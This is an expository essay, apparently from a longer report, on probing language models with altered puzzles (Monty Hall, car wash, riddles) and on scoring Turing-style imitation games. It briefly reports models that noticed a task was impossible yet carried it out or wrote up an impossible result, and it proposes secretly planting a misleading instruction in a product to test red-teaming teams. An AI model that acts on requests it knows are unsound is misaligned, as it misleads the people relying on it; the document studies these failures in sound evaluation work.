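Collins has criticised claims about artificial intelligence for decades, and a critic may choose examples that suit the argument. He and his colleagues openly call their physics study a demonstration rather than an experiment, and they think critics should produce as many such demonstrations as possible. Their prompts are not a fair sample of physics questions.

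Collins and Thorne's explanation of progress is harder to test. They argue that models often seem to become cleverer because people have published the answers or developers have corrected the models by hand. They use this to explain why models now solve a variation on the Monty Hall puzzle that ChatGPT once got wrong. This lets them treat a failure as evidence that models don't understand and a later success as evidence that somebody wrote the answer down. They accept that better designs and training also improve models, but they don't say how to tell which explanation applies in a given case.

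Testers could keep a set of questions unpublished and give them to each new generation of models. If newer models did better while the questions were still unpublished and undiscussed, Collins and Thorne's explanation would not account for the improvement. The questions would have to differ from published ones in more than wording, and the testers would need an assurance that the developers had not trained on earlier test conversations.

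Their statement of method is also one-sided, because they mention using knowledge of the system to explain away a model's successes but not its failures. A pair can correct for this by examining bad answers as carefully as good ones, for example by rewording a question before counting a failure. It would also help if one partner expected the model to do well. The two could agree on the questions and the marking before seeing any answers, so that neither could drop an inconvenient result.

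### A test of pairing itself

As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a controlled comparison of paired testers and testers working alone. The closest is a randomised study, *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* (Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues, 2021). Paid online workers read short passages from Wikipedia and wrote five questions about each. Some tried their questions on a language model and earned 15 cents for each one that fooled it, while others wrote questions without a model.

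The chance to try out questions and earn a bonus seems to have made surprisingly little difference. BERT, one of the study's two models, gave exactly the right answer to 30 per cent of a sample of questions from workers who were trying to fool it, and to 33 per cent of those from workers who saw no model. The sample came only from passages where at least one question had fooled BERT, which should have favoured the workers who were trying to fool it. But the study can't show what an expert would gain from a partner who understands the system, because these workers were not subject experts and nobody helped them understand why BERT failed.

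A two-by-two design could show this by varying knowledge of the subject and knowledge of the system separately. Every team would have two people and test the same model for the same length of time. The table shows the four kinds of team, with invented figures for the average number of faults each might find.

| | Nobody understands the system | One member understands the system |
|---|---|---|
| No subject expert | Two lay people: 2 faults | A systems specialist and a lay person: 4 faults |
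| One subject expert | A subject expert and a lay person: 6 faults | A subject expert and a systems specialist: 12 faults |

In this example, adding a systems specialist helps a team find two more faults if it has no subject expert and six more if it has one. The difference of four is the benefit of combining the two kinds of knowledge. If the mixed team had found only eight faults, each specialist would have contributed the same amount regardless of the partner. Organisers could check whether the partners need to talk by adding teams whose two specialists work separately and then pool their results.

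Other subject experts should confirm each fault without knowing which team reported it, and count duplicates once. Otherwise a team could score well by reporting every odd phrase.

The organisers couldn't tell from the number of faults whether a team had explained them correctly. To test this, they could secretly add a misleading instruction to the product for half of the teams of each kind. They would then know which teams' wrong answers could have come from the instruction, and could see how often each kind of team noticed it or blamed an instruction that wasn't there. Although organisers can't randomly choose who is an expert, they can assign partners at random so that the most capable experts don't all end up with the most capable systems specialists.

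## Questions that people and models answer differently

Checking what the models wrote about an impossible gravitational-wave detection required physicists, but a tester can also expose a language model without specialist knowledge. One way is to change a detail in a familiar puzzle so that the usual answer is wrong, then give the altered puzzle to people and models and compare their answers.

### Three versions of the Monty Hall problem

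In the Monty Hall problem, named after the host of an American game show, a car is in one of three boxes and goats are in the other two. A contestant who wants the car picks box A. The host knows where the car is and always opens one of the other boxes to reveal a goat. Suppose he opens box C and lets the contestant switch to B.

Switching doubles the contestant's chance of winning, though many people think the odds are now even. Imagine 600 games in which the contestant picks A. The car is in each box in 200 of them. When it is in A, the host can open either of the other boxes, so he opens C in about 100 games. When it is in B, he has to open C in all 200. When it is in C, he never opens C. That makes about 300 games in which the contestant sees a goat in C. The car is in B in 200 of these games and in A in about 100, so switching wins two times out of three.

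Colin Fraser, a data scientist at Meta, exposes the weaknesses of language models as a sideline, according to the interview *how to outwit generative ai*. In 2023 he gave ChatGPT the standard Monty Hall puzzle, and it answered correctly. Collins and Thorne recount that when he made the doors on the boxes glass, ChatGPT still recommended switching, although the contestant only has to look for the car. Within about a year, models were answering this version correctly.

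Another variation of the Monty Hall problem has only two doors. The contestant picks the first, and the host reveals a goat behind the second. Switching can't win, because the contestant would get the goat. Mind Matters (2025), a commentary site, reports that ChatGPT treated this as the ordinary version and went through the usual calculation.

Collins and Thorne wrote their own version of the Monty Hall problem because they wanted one that nobody had discussed. After an apocalypse, the few survivors agree to play the Monty Hall game. The contestant picks box A, and the host opens box C to reveal a goat. Should the contestant switch? In the last week of April 2025, they put this question to 20 models, and all 20 advised switching to B to win the car. Seven of the answers mentioned the apocalypse, but none raised the possibility that it might change what the contestant wants. Claude's answer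 mentioned that resources would be limited, then added that "the math remains the same".

Collins and Thorne also asked people. In all ten replies they kept, people considered that a goat might now be worth more than a car. Several pointed out that survivors could eat or milk the goat, and one added that there would be no petrol for the car.

A contestant who wants a goat should keep box A instead of following the standard advice to switch. In the 300 games where the host opens C, box A contains a goat in 200 and box B in only 100, so keeping A gives a two-thirds chance of a goat. One person suggested switching to C, where the goat is already visible, which would be the best choice if the rules allowed it.

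Two people wrongly thought that A and B were equally likely to contain a goat, and others said they weren't sure. The models all gave the right odds for the car, but none of their answers addressed whether the contestant would want it.

### How good the comparison is

Collins and Thorne compared human and model answers, knowing which came from people. This wasn't a full imitation game, because it had no judge and nobody pretended to be anyone else, but it could give a judge a useful question to ask.

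The models also didn't make a logical mistake, because the question doesn't say what the contestant wants, and people playing the Monty Hall game are normally trying to win the car. The best answer would cover both a contestant who wants the car and one who doesn't, as some people's answers did. But the models never considered the contestant's situation, and this weakness could matter a good deal when someone asks for advice and leaves the obvious unsaid.

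Collins and Thorne first explained the standard puzzle and its solution to the people, but not to the models, presumably so that the people would know as much about it as the models did. But someone who has just learned the answer and then gets the same question with an apocalypse added will probably suspect that the apocalypse matters. Collins and Thorne could have removed this difference by giving the models the same lesson. They also don't say how they found the participants, some of whom may have known what Collins thinks of language models.

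Fourteen people replied, but Collins and Thorne dropped four of the replies, two because they gave only a yes or no and two because they disputed the standard solution. Dropping answers after reading them can easily make a result look neater than it was. Even if none of these four people had thought about the value of a goat, 10 of 14 people would have done so, compared with none of 20 models. If people and models were equally likely to think of it, a split this large would occur by chance less than once in 100,000 times.

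That figure was calculated as if the models were independent, but six were versions of ChatGPT and four were versions of Gemini. With only one model from each of the ten companies, the odds against chance would still be about 2,000 to one. The contrast is real, although it comes from one question and models that are now old.

### Overshadowing

Collins and Thorne use the term "overshadowing" for a model's tendency to give the well-known answer to a familiar problem when a changed detail makes that answer wrong. They borrow the term from machine-learning research and illustrate it with two questions that Nikhil Anand asked GPT-4o.

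The first is based on Schrödinger's cat, a thought experiment in which the survival of a cat in a box depends on whether a radioactive atom decays. Anand's version puts a dead cat into the box and asks for the probability that it is alive a day later. GPT-4o answered 50 per cent.

The second question is based on a puzzle about a farmer who has to cross a river with a wolf, a goat and a cabbage, in a boat that holds him and one other item. If he leaves them alone, the wolf will eat the goat, or the goat will eat the cabbage. He therefore takes the goat across first, leaves it there and goes back, and needs several more trips to get everything across. Anand left out the wolf and the cabbage and asked how a farmer and a goat could cross in a boat that holds them both. They can row across together, but GPT-4o gave a complicated solution in which the farmer left the goat on the far side and went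 back.

In a model's training data, a question about a cat, a box and a radioactive isotope nearly always leads to a discussion of Schrödinger's cat. The cat in Anand's question is dead from the start, but the word "dead" does little to distinguish the question, because discussions of the original often mention a dead cat too. A person also recognises Schrödinger's cat, but will usually notice that this cat is already dead and can't be alive when the box is opened.

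Overshadowing differs from a shortage of information. A model may fail to answer a question about an unpublished laboratory technique because nobody has written about it, whereas it fails with the dead cat because people have written so much about the live one. Collins and Thorne think the apocalypse question could be described either way, as a new problem or as an old one whose usual solution was too familiar.

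Anand's examples are single answers from one model, and testers tend to publish the funny answers. Larger studies have since tested both models and people on many altered puzzles.

### Riddles without the trick

In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) collected 30 riddles from the internet and rewrote each one to remove the trick. In one original, a cowboy arrives in town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday, which is possible because Friday is his horse's name. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, which is simply three days after Friday.

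They gave both versions to nine models, ten times each, and asked for one definitive answer with a one-sentence explanation. They also gave 100 people at Princeton University three original and three altered riddles each, on paper and without a time limit. These were the shares of correct answers:

| | Original riddles | Riddles without the trick | All riddles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine models | 84.9% | 50.7% | 67.9% |
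| 100 people | 50.5% | 80.5% | 65.8% |

The totals in the last column are nearly the same, so a judge who asked a mixture of riddles and counted the correct answers would have learned almost nothing about who was human. The judge would have needed to compare the two kinds of riddle, because people and models tended to fail on opposite kinds. When the models got an altered riddle wrong, 90.8 per cent of the time they had invented a trick for it.

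Fascendini and colleagues also tested whether the models had memorised the originals. They gave each model the first 40 per cent of a riddle and asked it to continue word for word. The models reproduced up to 43 per cent of the riddles almost exactly. The better a model remembered a riddle, the more likely it was to solve it and the less likely it was to solve the altered version. This is more direct evidence of overshadowing than Anand's examples, because it connects the wrong answer to the model's memory of the original.

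The models' memory also affects the first column. Fascendini and colleagues excluded answers from people who already knew a riddle, so the human participants had to solve the originals, while the models could often recall the answers.

None of the models used an extended reasoning mode, in which a model works through a problem at length before replying. This might have helped with the altered riddles. Some altered riddles also had a sensible inventive answer, and some of the originals had a sensible literal one. Fascendini and colleagues accepted these answers in the main results, and reached the same conclusions when they counted only the intended ones.

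Gemini 3.1 Pro correctly took most of the altered riddles literally, while every other model treated the riddle as a trick question in more than a third of its answers.

### The car-wash question

In February 2026, a question spread across social media about someone who wants to wash their car at a car wash 50 metres away. Should they walk or drive? They should drive, because the car has to be there. People found this easy, but most chatbots recommended walking.

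*Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* is by Felix Wunderlich of Opper, a company that sells access to language models. He reports asking each model the question ten times, with a choice between "walk" and "drive" and space for a reason. Five models chose to drive every time, another 15 did so at least once, and 33 never did. A polling company put the same choice to 10,000 people, and 71.5 per cent chose to drive. Wunderlich writes that people did better than 48 of the 53 models, but his table shows 46.

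More than a quarter of the people polled got the question wrong, perhaps because they answered in a hurry, so a judge shouldn't rely too much on a single answer. Suppose a judge in a three-party game takes whoever says "drive" for the human and tosses a coin if both respondents give the same answer. If the human respondent answers like the people in the poll, the judge will be right about 86 per cent of the time against a model that always says "walk". The same judge would be right only about 36 per cent of the time, which is worse than chance, against Claude Opus 4.6, which always said "drive".

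Some models gave the right answer for strange reasons. In the first trial, Perplexity's Sonar argued that driving is better for the environment because walking burns calories and producing food causes pollution. In the ten later trials, it made the same argument but concluded each time that the person should walk. Claude Opus 4.5 suggested walking to the car wash and then driving the car through it, although the car was still at home.

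*Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026) sorts the wrong answers to a version of the question in which the car wash is 100 metres away. About 70 per cent of them considered only the distance. Another 20 per cent added supporting reasons, such as saving fuel. The remaining 10 per cent acknowledged that the car had to be at the car wash but still recommended walking.

In Opper's *I Want to Wash My Car*, a later poll of 35 models, 22 still wrongly chose to walk and 12 chose to drive. Opper has also published an answer in which Claude Opus 4.8 chose to drive and gave the right reason, but that was a single reply.

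### When a model knows the answer but doesn't use it

A model that recommends walking to a car wash may contain the knowledge that the car has to be there. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a set of reasoning instructions called STAR. With these instructions alone, the model recommended driving in all 20 trials, and then in all 100 trials of a repeat test. When the same instructions were part of a longer prompt of the kind companies use in their products, it recommended driving in none of 20 trials with one prompt and six of 20 with another. The model was the same in every test, so it must have contained the necessary knowledge each time.

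Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) studied this gap in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* using 1,145 requests that nobody could carry out. Some involve an unsuitable tool, such as a slotted spoon for carrying water. Others involve the wrong place, such as a petrol station for refuelling a battery-powered car, or the wrong order of events, such as buying umbrellas today to prevent yesterday's rain. In the rest, someone offers a substitute that no institution would accept, such as a photograph of banknotes as payment. Each request also contains numbers that could prompt a calculation. A model passes if it points out the problem and doesn't produce a plan.

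Of the 12 models tested, Claude Opus 4.7 did best, passing on 54.8 per cent of the requests. GPT-5.5 passed on 45.5 per cent, and eight models passed on fewer than 30 per cent. Models did worse when a request contained more numbers.

These rates don't measure how often the models fail in ordinary use. Wu and colleagues kept requests that a strong model had failed and rewrote those that were too easy for it, so their set is, as they acknowledge, difficult by design.

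Wu and colleagues found that GLM-5.1, a Chinese model, noticed the problem and declined 27 per cent of the requests. In another 44 per cent, it noticed the problem but carried out the request anyway. When the researchers asked models about the relevant fact without the surrounding task, the models often gave the right answer, even though they had not acted on it in the task.

A judge in an imitation game can likewise ask a respondent who recommends walking to the car wash what will happen on arrival. A person who had answered carelessly would probably laugh and correct the mistake. A model may correct it too, so the follow-up is better for diagnosing the failure than for identifying the machine.

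### When the right answer is misleading

A model can also answer an altered question correctly even if the alteration had no effect on its answer. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, point out that a model would pass the car-wash test if it simply tended to answer "drive". A tester can check for this by also asking about going to the car wash to buy a gift card. A person would walk, because the car isn't needed for that. A model that still answers "drive" probably isn't basing its answer on where the car has to be.

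Li and colleagues first studied this in seven models whose probabilities for each answer they could measure directly. They varied the distance to the car wash from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. For each distance, they calculated a score by subtracting the log probability of "drive" from the log probability of "walk", so a positive score means the model favours walking. For comparison, they did the same with a trip to a coffee shop, where walking is sensible if the shop is near.

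A model that understood the car had to be there would have a negative score, favouring driving, at every distance. All seven models' scores fell as the distance grew, for the car wash as well as the coffee shop, but the car wash scores were lower by a roughly constant amount. The need to bring the car made driving more likely but did not determine the answer. Six of the models favoured walking to a nearby car wash and switched to driving only at some point between 200 metres and 3 kilometres.

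The seventh, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, favoured driving to the car wash at every distance. Its score still fell with distance, and it only weakly preferred walking to a coffee shop 10 metres away. Its right answer about the car wash was largely due to a weak tendency to choose walking for any destination. In Wunderlich's test, which used slightly different wording, the same model chose to drive only once in ten attempts.

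Li and colleagues then wrote 100 pairs of questions about everyday decisions. The two questions in a pair differ by a small edit that reverses the sensible choice. In one pair, they replaced a couch with a lamp, which a person can carry. Winograd schemas, which test what a pronoun refers to, use a similar one-word change. The score for each model is

selectivity = *p*<sub>A</sub> − *p*<sub>R</sub>

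where *p*<sub>A</sub> is how often the model chooses the more demanding option, such as driving, when the situation requires it, and *p*<sub>R</sub> is how often it chooses that option after the edit has removed the requirement. A perfect respondent scores 1. One that always drives scores 0, and so does one that always walks. The table gives results for five of the ten models, with those of the people who had checked the questions.

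| Respondent | Chose the demanding option when necessary | Chose it when unnecessary | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 0.88 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 17% | 0.83 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 0.41 |
| People | 96% | 10% | 0.87 |

Claude Opus 4.6 never missed a real requirement, so it would have scored perfectly on a test that only had questions with a real requirement. But in 19 of the 100 situations where it no longer had a reason to choose the demanding option, it usually chose it anyway. All ten models made this mistake more often than they missed a real requirement.

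The human scores are inflated because Li and colleagues kept a pair only if at least four out of five people agreed on each answer, which removed the questions that divided people. On a less carefully chosen set, people would probably score lower, and the difference between them and the best models might disappear or reverse.

The models still did worst on questions like the original one, where something had to be at the destination. They answered these correctly 73 per cent of the time on average, compared with at least 92 per cent for every other kind of requirement. When asked whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tyres put on a car, they chose to drive only 46 per cent of the time.

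Li and colleagues also used the pairs to test prompts meant to fix the problem. They told four models to list the necessary conditions, break the goal into steps, or think step by step. Only one of these 12 combinations produced a reliable improvement, and it was small. They also told models to imagine that the most important object or place in the question was unavailable. This cut DeepSeek R1's selectivity from 0.84 to about 0.53, because the model began to infer requirements where there were none. A test that asked only about washing the car would not have detected this drop.

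Models can go wrong in the same way when they mark answers. Li and colleagues used GPT-5.4 as a marker and told it what requirement each pair was about. On questions where the requirement no longer applied, it marked 95 of 96 correct answers as wrong. Without that hint, it made no mistakes.

### Whether models improve only because people write more

Collins and Thorne use the Monty Hall versions to support their view that models seem to get cleverer because people publish answers or developers add corrections. In their account, new knowledge begins in conversation among a few people. Some of it gets into print, and eventually people agree on it and repeat it widely. A model does badly on a problem that is still at the start of this process because it has little text to learn from.

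Collins and Thorne make two claims. The modest one is that some sudden improvements on particular questions come from new text or manual corrections. Fascendini and colleagues' memory test makes this plausible, since models did better on riddles they could recite. The stronger claim is that models only seem to get cleverer because people do, and that they fail as soon as someone asks a new kind of question. However, Collins and Thorne also accept that better design and training can improve a model.

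Collins and Thorne themselves provide one piece of evidence against the stronger claim. After ChatGPT had learned to deal with glass doors, Collins tried a version with ordinary doors in which the goats defecated on their way into the boxes. The droppings would show where the goats were, and therefore where the car was. ChatGPT answered perfectly. Probably nobody had published this puzzle before, and Collins and Thorne admit that they don't know how the model solved it. If the puzzle wasn't really new, because the droppings reveal the car's location just as the glass does, then the model still used an idea from one puzzle to solve another that looked quite different, which is much of what people mean by reasoning.

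The car-wash results support the same conclusion. According to Li and colleagues, the question appeared on social media on 15 February 2026, and Wunderlich published his results four days later. Grok-4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, two of the five models that were right every time, came out in 2025, so they are very unlikely to have learned the answer from the online discussion.

The results also don't show steady progress from older models to newer ones. Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, a small, old model, got a perfect score, though this may reflect a preference for driving, since Wunderlich didn't ask about gift cards. GPT-5 chose to drive seven times out of ten, but its successors, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, never did.

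The paired questions are a better test because a general preference can't produce a high score. Li and colleagues finalized the wording of their 100 pairs before testing any models on them, so nobody had published the answers. DeepSeek V4 Pro still did about as well as the people. The riddle study allows a similar comparison between two generations of one model. Gemini 2.5 Pro had one of the largest drops in accuracy between the original and altered riddles, and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the smallest, although the altered riddles were new to both.

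Collins and Thorne could object that only the wording was new. Plenty of books mention heavy couches, and altered puzzles had been common online for several years before Gemini 3.1 Pro appeared, so its developers may have trained it to watch for them. Li and colleagues also used Claude to draft their questions, which might have made them more like the text that models handle well. These objections are reasonable, but they weaken the stronger claim, because if a model can learn from some altered puzzles how to solve others, people don't have to write down each solution before the model can find it.

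An unsolved problem in mathematics would be a cleaner test, because a model that solved it could not have copied the solution. But a solution might not settle the argument with Collins and Thorne. They make an exception for what they call hypernormal science, such as molecular biology, in which researchers agree so completely on their methods that progress consists of solving set puzzles. They expect machines to contribute there. If they count mathematics as hypernormal, a new proof by a model would be compatible with their view, though still hard to reconcile with their statement that models fail once a question goes beyond what people have written.

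In their April 2026 paper, Collins and Thorne predict that models will handle the apocalypse question within a year or two, because people will have read about it and discussed it. If models do start to mention the goat, a second question in the style of Li and colleagues could help show why. In this version, the survivors have a large herd of goats and plenty of petrol, but they need a car to reach a hospital. A model that had merely learned to connect an apocalypse with a preference for goats would recommend sticking with box A, while one that had worked out what the survivors needed would recommend switching to B.

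### Thirteen kinds of failure

In June 2026, Collins and Thorne, with Paul Newbury and Robert Evans, published *More Problems of Large Language Models in Comparison with Human Knowledge*. The paper classifies language model failures into 13 kinds and gives an example of each. It attributes all of them mainly to where models get their information.

Three of the 13 are failures of reflexivity. People usually consider whether they know enough about a subject before making a claim about it, and Collins and his colleagues argue that models don't. Four others concern how models interact with people, and the remaining six are simple technical mistakes.

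Cardiff Met's *New research identifies fundamental weaknesses in AI language models* (2026) argues that people acquire a "classroom sensibility" from an early age, learning to tell whether information is reliable, when they have enough evidence, and when to admit that they don't know. They also develop a moral compass. In its account, models learn from huge quantities of text without this upbringing, and they have a "response imperative", a tendency to answer whether or not they have a good basis.

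Some failures in the tests already described seem to fit. The models that wrote up the impossible gravitational-wave detection illustrate the response imperative, since they produced an article when they should have questioned the request. When GLM-5.1 noticed that a task was impossible but carried it out anyway, the problem seems to have been how it dealt with the person asking. A wrong answer to Turing's addition would presumably count as a technical mistake, unless a persona prompt had asked for it.

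To sort a failure into one of these groups, a tester would have to read the model's explanation and ask follow-up questions, because the same wrong answer can have different causes. A model might recommend walking to the car wash because it is following a familiar pattern, or because it has noticed the problem but goes along with the question.

Some of the results are also hard to explain by the sources of a model's knowledge alone. Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from always choosing to drive to never choosing it when only the prompt around the question changed. It had learned from the same text in both cases, so that text can't explain why it failed in one and succeeded in the other.

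## Scoring a game and learning from the judges' reasons

Judges in an imitation game guess who is who, often giving a confidence rating and a written reason for each guess. Interpreting these takes more steps than marking an answer to the car-wash question right or wrong. Researchers have to turn the guesses into a score, decide how much the score proves, and work out from the reasons what gave the model away or helped it pass. Segersven and Henttonen's Finnish test of GPT-5.2, published in September 2026, is a good example because they report the counts and analyse the reasons.

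### How the Finnish test worked

Segersven and Henttonen preregistered the prediction that judges would identify the model more often than chance. They expected this because models have much less Finnish than English to learn from, and everyday Finnish differs markedly from the formal language of most published text. Also, in an earlier imitation game, even Finnish Somalis who had grown up in Finland had found it hard to pass as majority Finns.

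The participants came from a Tampere University database and took part online, each as both judge and respondent. The software paired each person with the next one to log in. In every round, the judge chose which respondent seemed human, rated their confidence in that choice from 1 ("uncertain") to 4 ("completely certain") and wrote down a reason. The final verdict covered the whole conversation. Games had no time limit and lasted 30 to 100 minutes. The 36 judges who finished played one game each, for a total of 178 rounds.

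The model was also instructed to make each answer about as long as the human's, so judges could not use length as a clue. The paper describes the limit in words, but the prompt gives it in characters. The instruction gave the model information about the human respondent that a human imitator would not have had, and when the human wrote only a few words, the model's answer was also short and left the judge little to examine. Segersven and Henttonen acknowledge that this may have helped the model and suggest running games with and without the instruction.

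### A prompt written by the model

People with a good idea of what would seem human wrote the persona that helped GPT-4.5 pass in California. To reduce that kind of help, Segersven and Henttonen told GPT-5.2 that they were organising a Turing test for a study of language and culture, and asked it to suggest a prompt for the imitator. They used its suggestion in every game, adding only the instruction about length.

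The prompt describes a Finnish student or working adult, aged 18 to 35, who is used to typing quickly on a phone. Replies should be short, with small hesitations, everyday expressions and the occasional unfinished sentence. The imitator may forget details, change its mind, dodge a question or be sarcastic. It should avoid lists, textbook structure, constant friendly agreement and understanding everything too quickly.

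People had written much the same instructions for earlier tests. Bergen had suggested that models may be better at seeming human than at working out what that takes, and the prompt GPT-5.2 wrote is some evidence against this. But descriptions of successful persona prompts had been public for years and may have been in its training data. Segersven and Henttonen also ran no games with a plain prompt or a human-written persona, so their results don't show how much the model's own prompt helped.

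Having the model write its own personas is most useful for comparing languages or groups. If a researcher writes one persona for Finns and another for Americans, a difference in the results may only mean that one persona was better written. When the model writes both in reply to the same request, the quality of the writing becomes part of what the test measures. The researcher still has to word the request, as Segersven and Henttonen acknowledge. A model can also give a different reply each time, so a careful comparison would use several generated personas for each group.

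### The identification ratio

The usual score in sociological imitation games is the identification ratio. Segersven and Henttonen first counted every verdict with a confidence rating of 1 as undecided, then calculated

identification ratio = (correct − incorrect) / (correct + incorrect + undecided)

| | Correct | Incorrect | Undecided | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final verdicts | 17 | 16 | 3 | (17 − 16) / 36 = 0.03 |
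| Rounds | 66 | 70 | 42 | (66 − 70) / 178 = −0.02 |

The ratio is 1 if every verdict is correct, −1 if every verdict is wrong, and 0 if judges are right as often as they are wrong. Guessing would produce a ratio of 0 on average.

When nobody is undecided and the share of correct verdicts is *p*, the ratio is *p* − (1 − *p*), or 2*p* − 1. This formula puts win rates from other studies on the same scale. Judges took GPT-4.5 with its persona for the human in 73 per cent of games, so they were right in 27 per cent, and the ratio is 2 × 0.27 − 1 = −0.46. ELIZA won 23 per cent of games, so its ratio is 0.54.

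*Normality and the Turing Test* (2025) argues that Turing's test is about whether judges can tell the machine from a human, not whether they mistake it for one. If so, the best possible score for an imitator is 0. GPT-4.5 was nearly as far from 0 as ELIZA, but in the opposite direction.

A ratio of 0 can also result from very different behaviour. The ratio is 0 if 18 judges are right and 18 are wrong, but also if all 36 say they have no idea. In the 2006 game in which Collins posed as a gravitational-wave physicist, seven of the nine judges were undecided and two were wrong, which gives (0 − 2) / 9 = −0.22. From the ratio alone, Collins seems to have mildly fooled the judges as a group, although most of them declined to choose.

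In the Finnish test, nearly a quarter of the rounds were classed as undecided because judges gave their pick the lowest confidence rating. Including these 42 picks would have raised the ratio for the rounds from −0.02 to 0.21 if all had been right, or lowered it to −0.26 if all had been wrong. Researchers should therefore publish the numbers of right, wrong and undecided rounds along with the ratio.

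Adding all the rounds together also gives more weight to judges who ask more questions. Judges had between 3 and 13 rounds each, and one with 13 counts for more than four with 3 each. So Segersven and Henttonen calculated a separate ratio for each judge and averaged them, which gave −0.03. The difference is tiny here, but it could be large if one unusually good or bad judge kept asking questions.

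### Why a score near zero is not proof

Segersven and Henttonen decided in advance that the model would pass if the final verdicts did not differ significantly from chance, and it did pass. But this rule makes passing easier in a small study, because with few judges even a real difference is unlikely to be significant.

*People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* uses ELIZA to address this problem. A model passes only if judges detect ELIZA, but not the model, significantly more often than chance. Detecting ELIZA shows that the experiment can catch a crude program, but not that it could catch a good imitator with a slight but consistent flaw. The Finnish test had no crude program for comparison.

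Each final verdict scores 1 if correct, −1 if incorrect and 0 if undecided. The 36 scores have a mean of 0.03 and a standard deviation of 0.97, so the standard error is 0.97/√36, or about 0.16. A 95 per cent confidence interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the mean, from roughly −0.30 to 0.36. If nobody had been undecided, these limits would correspond to judges being right 35 and 68 per cent of the time.

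The Finnish result fits both judges who cannot tell the model from a person at all and judges who would be right two times out of three. If the judges would be right 60 per cent of the time in the long run, a test with 36 of them would show a significant difference from chance only about one time in four.

The 70 per cent in Turing's prediction corresponds to a ratio of 0.40, which is above the interval, even though the Finnish judges had much longer than the five minutes he specified. The test is therefore fairly good evidence that GPT-5.2 fulfils Turing's prediction among judges of this kind.

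The result is much weaker evidence about how Finnish judges compare with American ones. Segersven and Henttonen predicted that the Finnish judges would do better, but they tested only whether the judges did better than chance. GPT-5 won 59 per cent of its fifteen-minute games against Jones and Bergen's participants, which gives a ratio of −0.18. The Finnish ratio of 0.03 is higher, as they predicted, but the difference is small enough to be chance, and the two tests used different models and prompts. The Finnish setting may have made imitation harder, but not hard enough for the model to fail.

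### Equivalence testing

*Beyond "Non-Significant" Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026), a guide for researchers in the life sciences, explains equivalence testing, a way to test whether a difference is too small to matter. No experiment can show that a difference is exactly zero, but researchers can decide beforehand how large a difference would matter and then try to rule out differences of that size in both directions.

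Suppose researchers decide that judges who are right between 40 and 60 per cent of the time are close enough to guessing. The identification ratio then has to lie between −0.2 and 0.2. They test two hypotheses, that the true ratio is 0.2 or more and that it is −0.2 or less, and they can claim equivalence only if they reject both. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, gives the formula for a single group, which divides the distance between the mean and each bound by the standard error. For the Finnish final verdicts:

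upper bound: (0.028 − 0.2) / 0.162 = −1.06

lower bound: (0.028 + 0.2) / 0.162 = 1.41

With 36 judges, the first result would have to be −1.69 or lower and the second 1.69 or higher. Neither meets its threshold, so the final verdicts don't establish equivalence. A quicker way to get the same answer is to calculate a 90 per cent confidence interval and check whether all of it lies between the bounds. Here the interval runs from −0.25 to 0.30, which is not entirely between them.

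The result is different when the model is judged round by round. The judges' own ratios averaged −0.03, with a standard deviation of 0.53, which is small because an average over about five rounds varies less than a single verdict. The 90 per cent interval, −0.18 to 0.12, is within the bounds, so the model was practically equivalent to a person by this standard. This is partly because the many undecided verdicts pulled the judges' ratios towards zero.

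Lakens points out that an ordinary test combined with an equivalence test has four possible outcomes. With bounds of −0.2 and 0.2, imitation games provide examples of three, and the fourth is easy to invent:

| Significantly different from chance? | Equivalent to chance? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | GPT-4.5 with its persona, ratio −0.46 |
| No | No | Finnish final verdicts, 0.03 |
| No | Yes | Finnish rounds, averaged by judge, −0.03 |
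| Yes | Yes | 10,000 judges who are right 52 per cent of the time, 0.04 |

Segersven and Henttonen's rule for passing gives the second and third rows the same result, even though judges in the third row have been shown to be close to guessing, while we don't know whether those in the second can tell the difference. The fourth row would fail the rule because judges catch the model 52 times in 100, a difference from chance that few people would care about.

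Researchers have to set the equivalence bounds before seeing the data, because otherwise they could choose bounds that give the result they want. The Finnish final verdicts, for example, would just miss equivalence with bounds of −0.3 and 0.3 but would achieve it with bounds of −0.31 and 0.31.

Imitation games have no agreed standard for how close a model must come to a person to count as indistinguishable. Tomek and colleagues mention that drug regulators, by contrast, have a fixed range within which a copy of a medicine counts as equivalent to the original. Lakens suggests that researchers without a better reason for choosing bounds should set them at the smallest effect their sample can reliably examine. That would be a bad rule for Turing tests, because the smallest studies would get the widest bounds. With 36 judges, the bounds would be about −0.47 and 0.47, so a model could count as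 indistinguishable even if judges identified it in 70 per cent of games.

### How many judges a test needs

The number of judges depends on how narrow the bounds are. Final verdicts have a standard deviation of about 1 when judges are guessing. If the true ratio is 0 and researchers want an 80 per cent chance of establishing equivalence, the formula in Lakens's paper, adapted to a single group, gives

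number of judges = (1.645 + 1.282)² / bound²

Halving the bound quadruples the number of judges required. A bound of 0.2 requires about 214 judges, six times as many as the Finnish test had. A bound of 0.1, which means judges are right between 45 and 55 per cent of the time, requires about 857.

The Cardiff sociologists faced the same problem. According to the project page at Cardiff University, a main aim of their early fieldwork was to find a sample size at which identification ratios would change little when they repeated a study in the same place. They later ran about 200 games at a time.

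*Normality and the Turing Test* argues that failure in a single game indicates nothing, and notes that Turing later wanted a jury. One game can't settle whether a model passes, since a judge who guesses has an even chance of being right, but the transcript may still reveal a fault in the model.

### An equivalence test of simulated students

Some researchers already report equivalence tests. *BEAGLE* (Wang, Cohn and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of the same name that uses a language model to simulate students learning to program. Language models tend to write correct code even when told to act like beginners, so the researchers blocked some of the simulated student's knowledge and kept it from correcting its mistakes too soon. Seventy-one people then watched replays of code being written and said whether the writer was a real student or an AI. They were right in 450 of 852 judgements,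 or 52.8 per cent.

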